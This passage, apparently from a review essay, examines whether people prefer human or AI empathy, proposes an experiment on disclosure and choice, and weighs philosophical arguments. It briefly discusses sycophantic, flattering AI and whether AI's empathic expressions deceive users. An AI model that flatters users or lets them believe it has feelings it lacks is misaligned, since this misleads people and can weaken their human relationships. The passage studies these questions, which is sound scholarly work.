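No finding here clearly contradicts the idea that people want both safety and care, but that is partly because the idea predicts so little in advance. Differences between the studies probably explain much of why the share of people who prefer a human ranges from a minority to more than four-fifths. Together, these two explanations would cover most of the findings, with moral objection accounting for the few people who never choose an AI.

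### An experiment to separate the wish for safety and care from differences in method

No published study has measured disclosure, blind ratings and choice together for the same trouble and the same human, though researchers could.

About 800 people each describe, in a sentence, two current troubles of similar seriousness, one they would be embarrassed for others to know about and one they would not. They also fill in a private checklist of relevant facts, such as whether they had lied or said something cruel. The researchers pick one of the two troubles at random for each person.

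Each participant then sees the same two possible listeners, a chatbot and a trained human volunteer with a name and a photograph, and says which one they want. The researchers assign the listener at random, and the participant writes to that listener about the trouble. Comparing the message with the checklist shows what the participant left out, which a word count can't show. With the participant's permission, the other listener also reads and answers the message. The participant rates both replies without being told who wrote them, then chooses who will answer a second message, and that listener answers it.

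If people weigh safety against care, embarrassment should make them more likely to want the chatbot and to leave facts out when writing to the volunteer. People with the less embarrassing trouble should choose the volunteer more often, even when they rated the chatbot's reply higher. If disclosure, ratings and choice point different ways mainly because the studies differ, they should mostly agree here, because the people, the trouble and the volunteer are the same for all three measures. People would then mostly choose the source whose reply they rated higher, and embarrassment would make little difference.

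With about 390 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share who want the chatbot. A mixed result is quite likely and would show how much each explanation contributes to the split.

### Whether preferring a human is a mistake

Perry (2023), in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, gives two reasons why it can be rational to turn down an AI's reply even if people rate it as better. First, someone who knows that an AI wrote the words can no longer feel that anyone shares her pain or joy. Second, people value human empathy because it is demanding and limited, so giving it to one person shows that she matters. An AI's empathy has "no emotional or time cost", so it doesn't show this. On this view, knowing that a person wrote a reply gives the recipient information that the text alone does not, and blind ratings leave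 it out.

In *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, Tagesson and Stenseke (2024) object that the value of empathy can't depend only on what the recipient thinks of the person giving it. A parent's empathy is good for a child whether or not the child believes in it, and therapy can help people who distrust therapists. They also argue that attitudes to AI can change. In one experiment they cite, people led to believe that an AI had caring motives found it more empathic than did people who thought it had manipulative motives or none.

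That experiment shows that beliefs affect ratings, which Perry would accept, but not that the belief was true. The parent is also a poor comparison, because a parent cares about the child, and it is disputed whether anything similar is true of an AI.

Tagesson and Stenseke's reply on effort is weaker. They cite research in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic and more willing to hug someone from another group. They doubt that the people who were hugged would have found the hugs less genuine if they had learned this. But the research studied the people who gave empathy, and nobody seems to have asked the people they hugged. Tagesson and Stenseke also imagine an AI that treats one user as more important than anyone else. This might make the user feel special, but the AI would still give up nothing for her.

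*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) examines how an AI's expressions of empathy affect the people who receive them, and sets aside whether an AI can really have empathy. In the researchers' own informal trials, which were not experiments, ChatGPT did not seem to tire, avoid strangers or favour some ethnic or religious groups over others, and it did not bend the rules of fairness for the person it was comforting. The paper also compares chatbots to television drama, in which viewers can feel deeply for a character they know is fictional.

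Despite their praise, they accept that people may feel most cared for when someone has willingly made an effort for them, though they call this an open question. They warn that an AI that sympathises with everything might encourage someone to exploit the people close to her. They also hold that users must know they are talking to an AI, because hiding it would be dishonest and manipulative. Finally, they warn that people used to tireless sympathy might come to find human sympathy disappointing. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* later found a small effect of this kind in an experiment with a flattering AI. None of this implies that people who prefer a human are mistaken.

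Wenger and colleagues cite *Does it matter if empathic AI has no empathy?* (Shteynberg, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) for the argument that AI's expressions of empathy are deceptive. If they are, high ratings don't justify them, because a successful deception also feels good. In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. He thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to have friends, not just the experience of having them.

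But the woman knows that she is typing to a chatbot, so she is not in Nozick's machine. People still dispute whether "I'm so sorry you're going through this" can deceive someone who knows where it comes from. It can if it makes her feel, against her better judgement, that somebody is sorry, but it needn't if she takes it like a well-chosen sympathy card, which can comfort people who know that the printer has never met them.

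Thornton compares empathic AI to a placebo and argues that even a clear benefit might not justify using it. A sugar pill can make a patient feel better, but a doctor who prescribes one in secret wrongs the patient, who may also go without a treatment that works. Openly labelled AI avoids the secrecy, but it could still replace a conversation with a friend.

*What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) takes a middle position, arguing that researchers should ask which abilities a particular use requires instead of looking for one "true" empathy. To help the woman word an apology, an AI may only need to work out how her remark sounded to her brother. But understanding is not enough if she wants someone to miss her mother with her.

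Inzlicht and Perry, who had argued for different sides, wrote the 2026 review *AI-Generated Empathy* with Desmond Ong and Amit Goldenberg. They do not treat the higher scores for AI's language as proof that the preference for humans is wrong. In an article by the Association for Psychological Science, Ong said that empathy between people builds a relationship they can turn to later. The article also says that researchers such as Molly Crockett of Princeton University distinguish the "thin" empathy of a chatbot's words from the "thick" empathy of a person who invests time and attention in someone.

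Whether the woman is mistaken therefore depends on what she wants. If she needs to calm down at midnight and refuses a chatbot because she assumes it will be useless, she may be wrong and miss out on real comfort. If she avoids a stranger because she expects contempt, she may be wrongly ruling out a person. But if she wants to know that someone cares, or to become closer to her friend, only the friend's clumsier reply may offer that.
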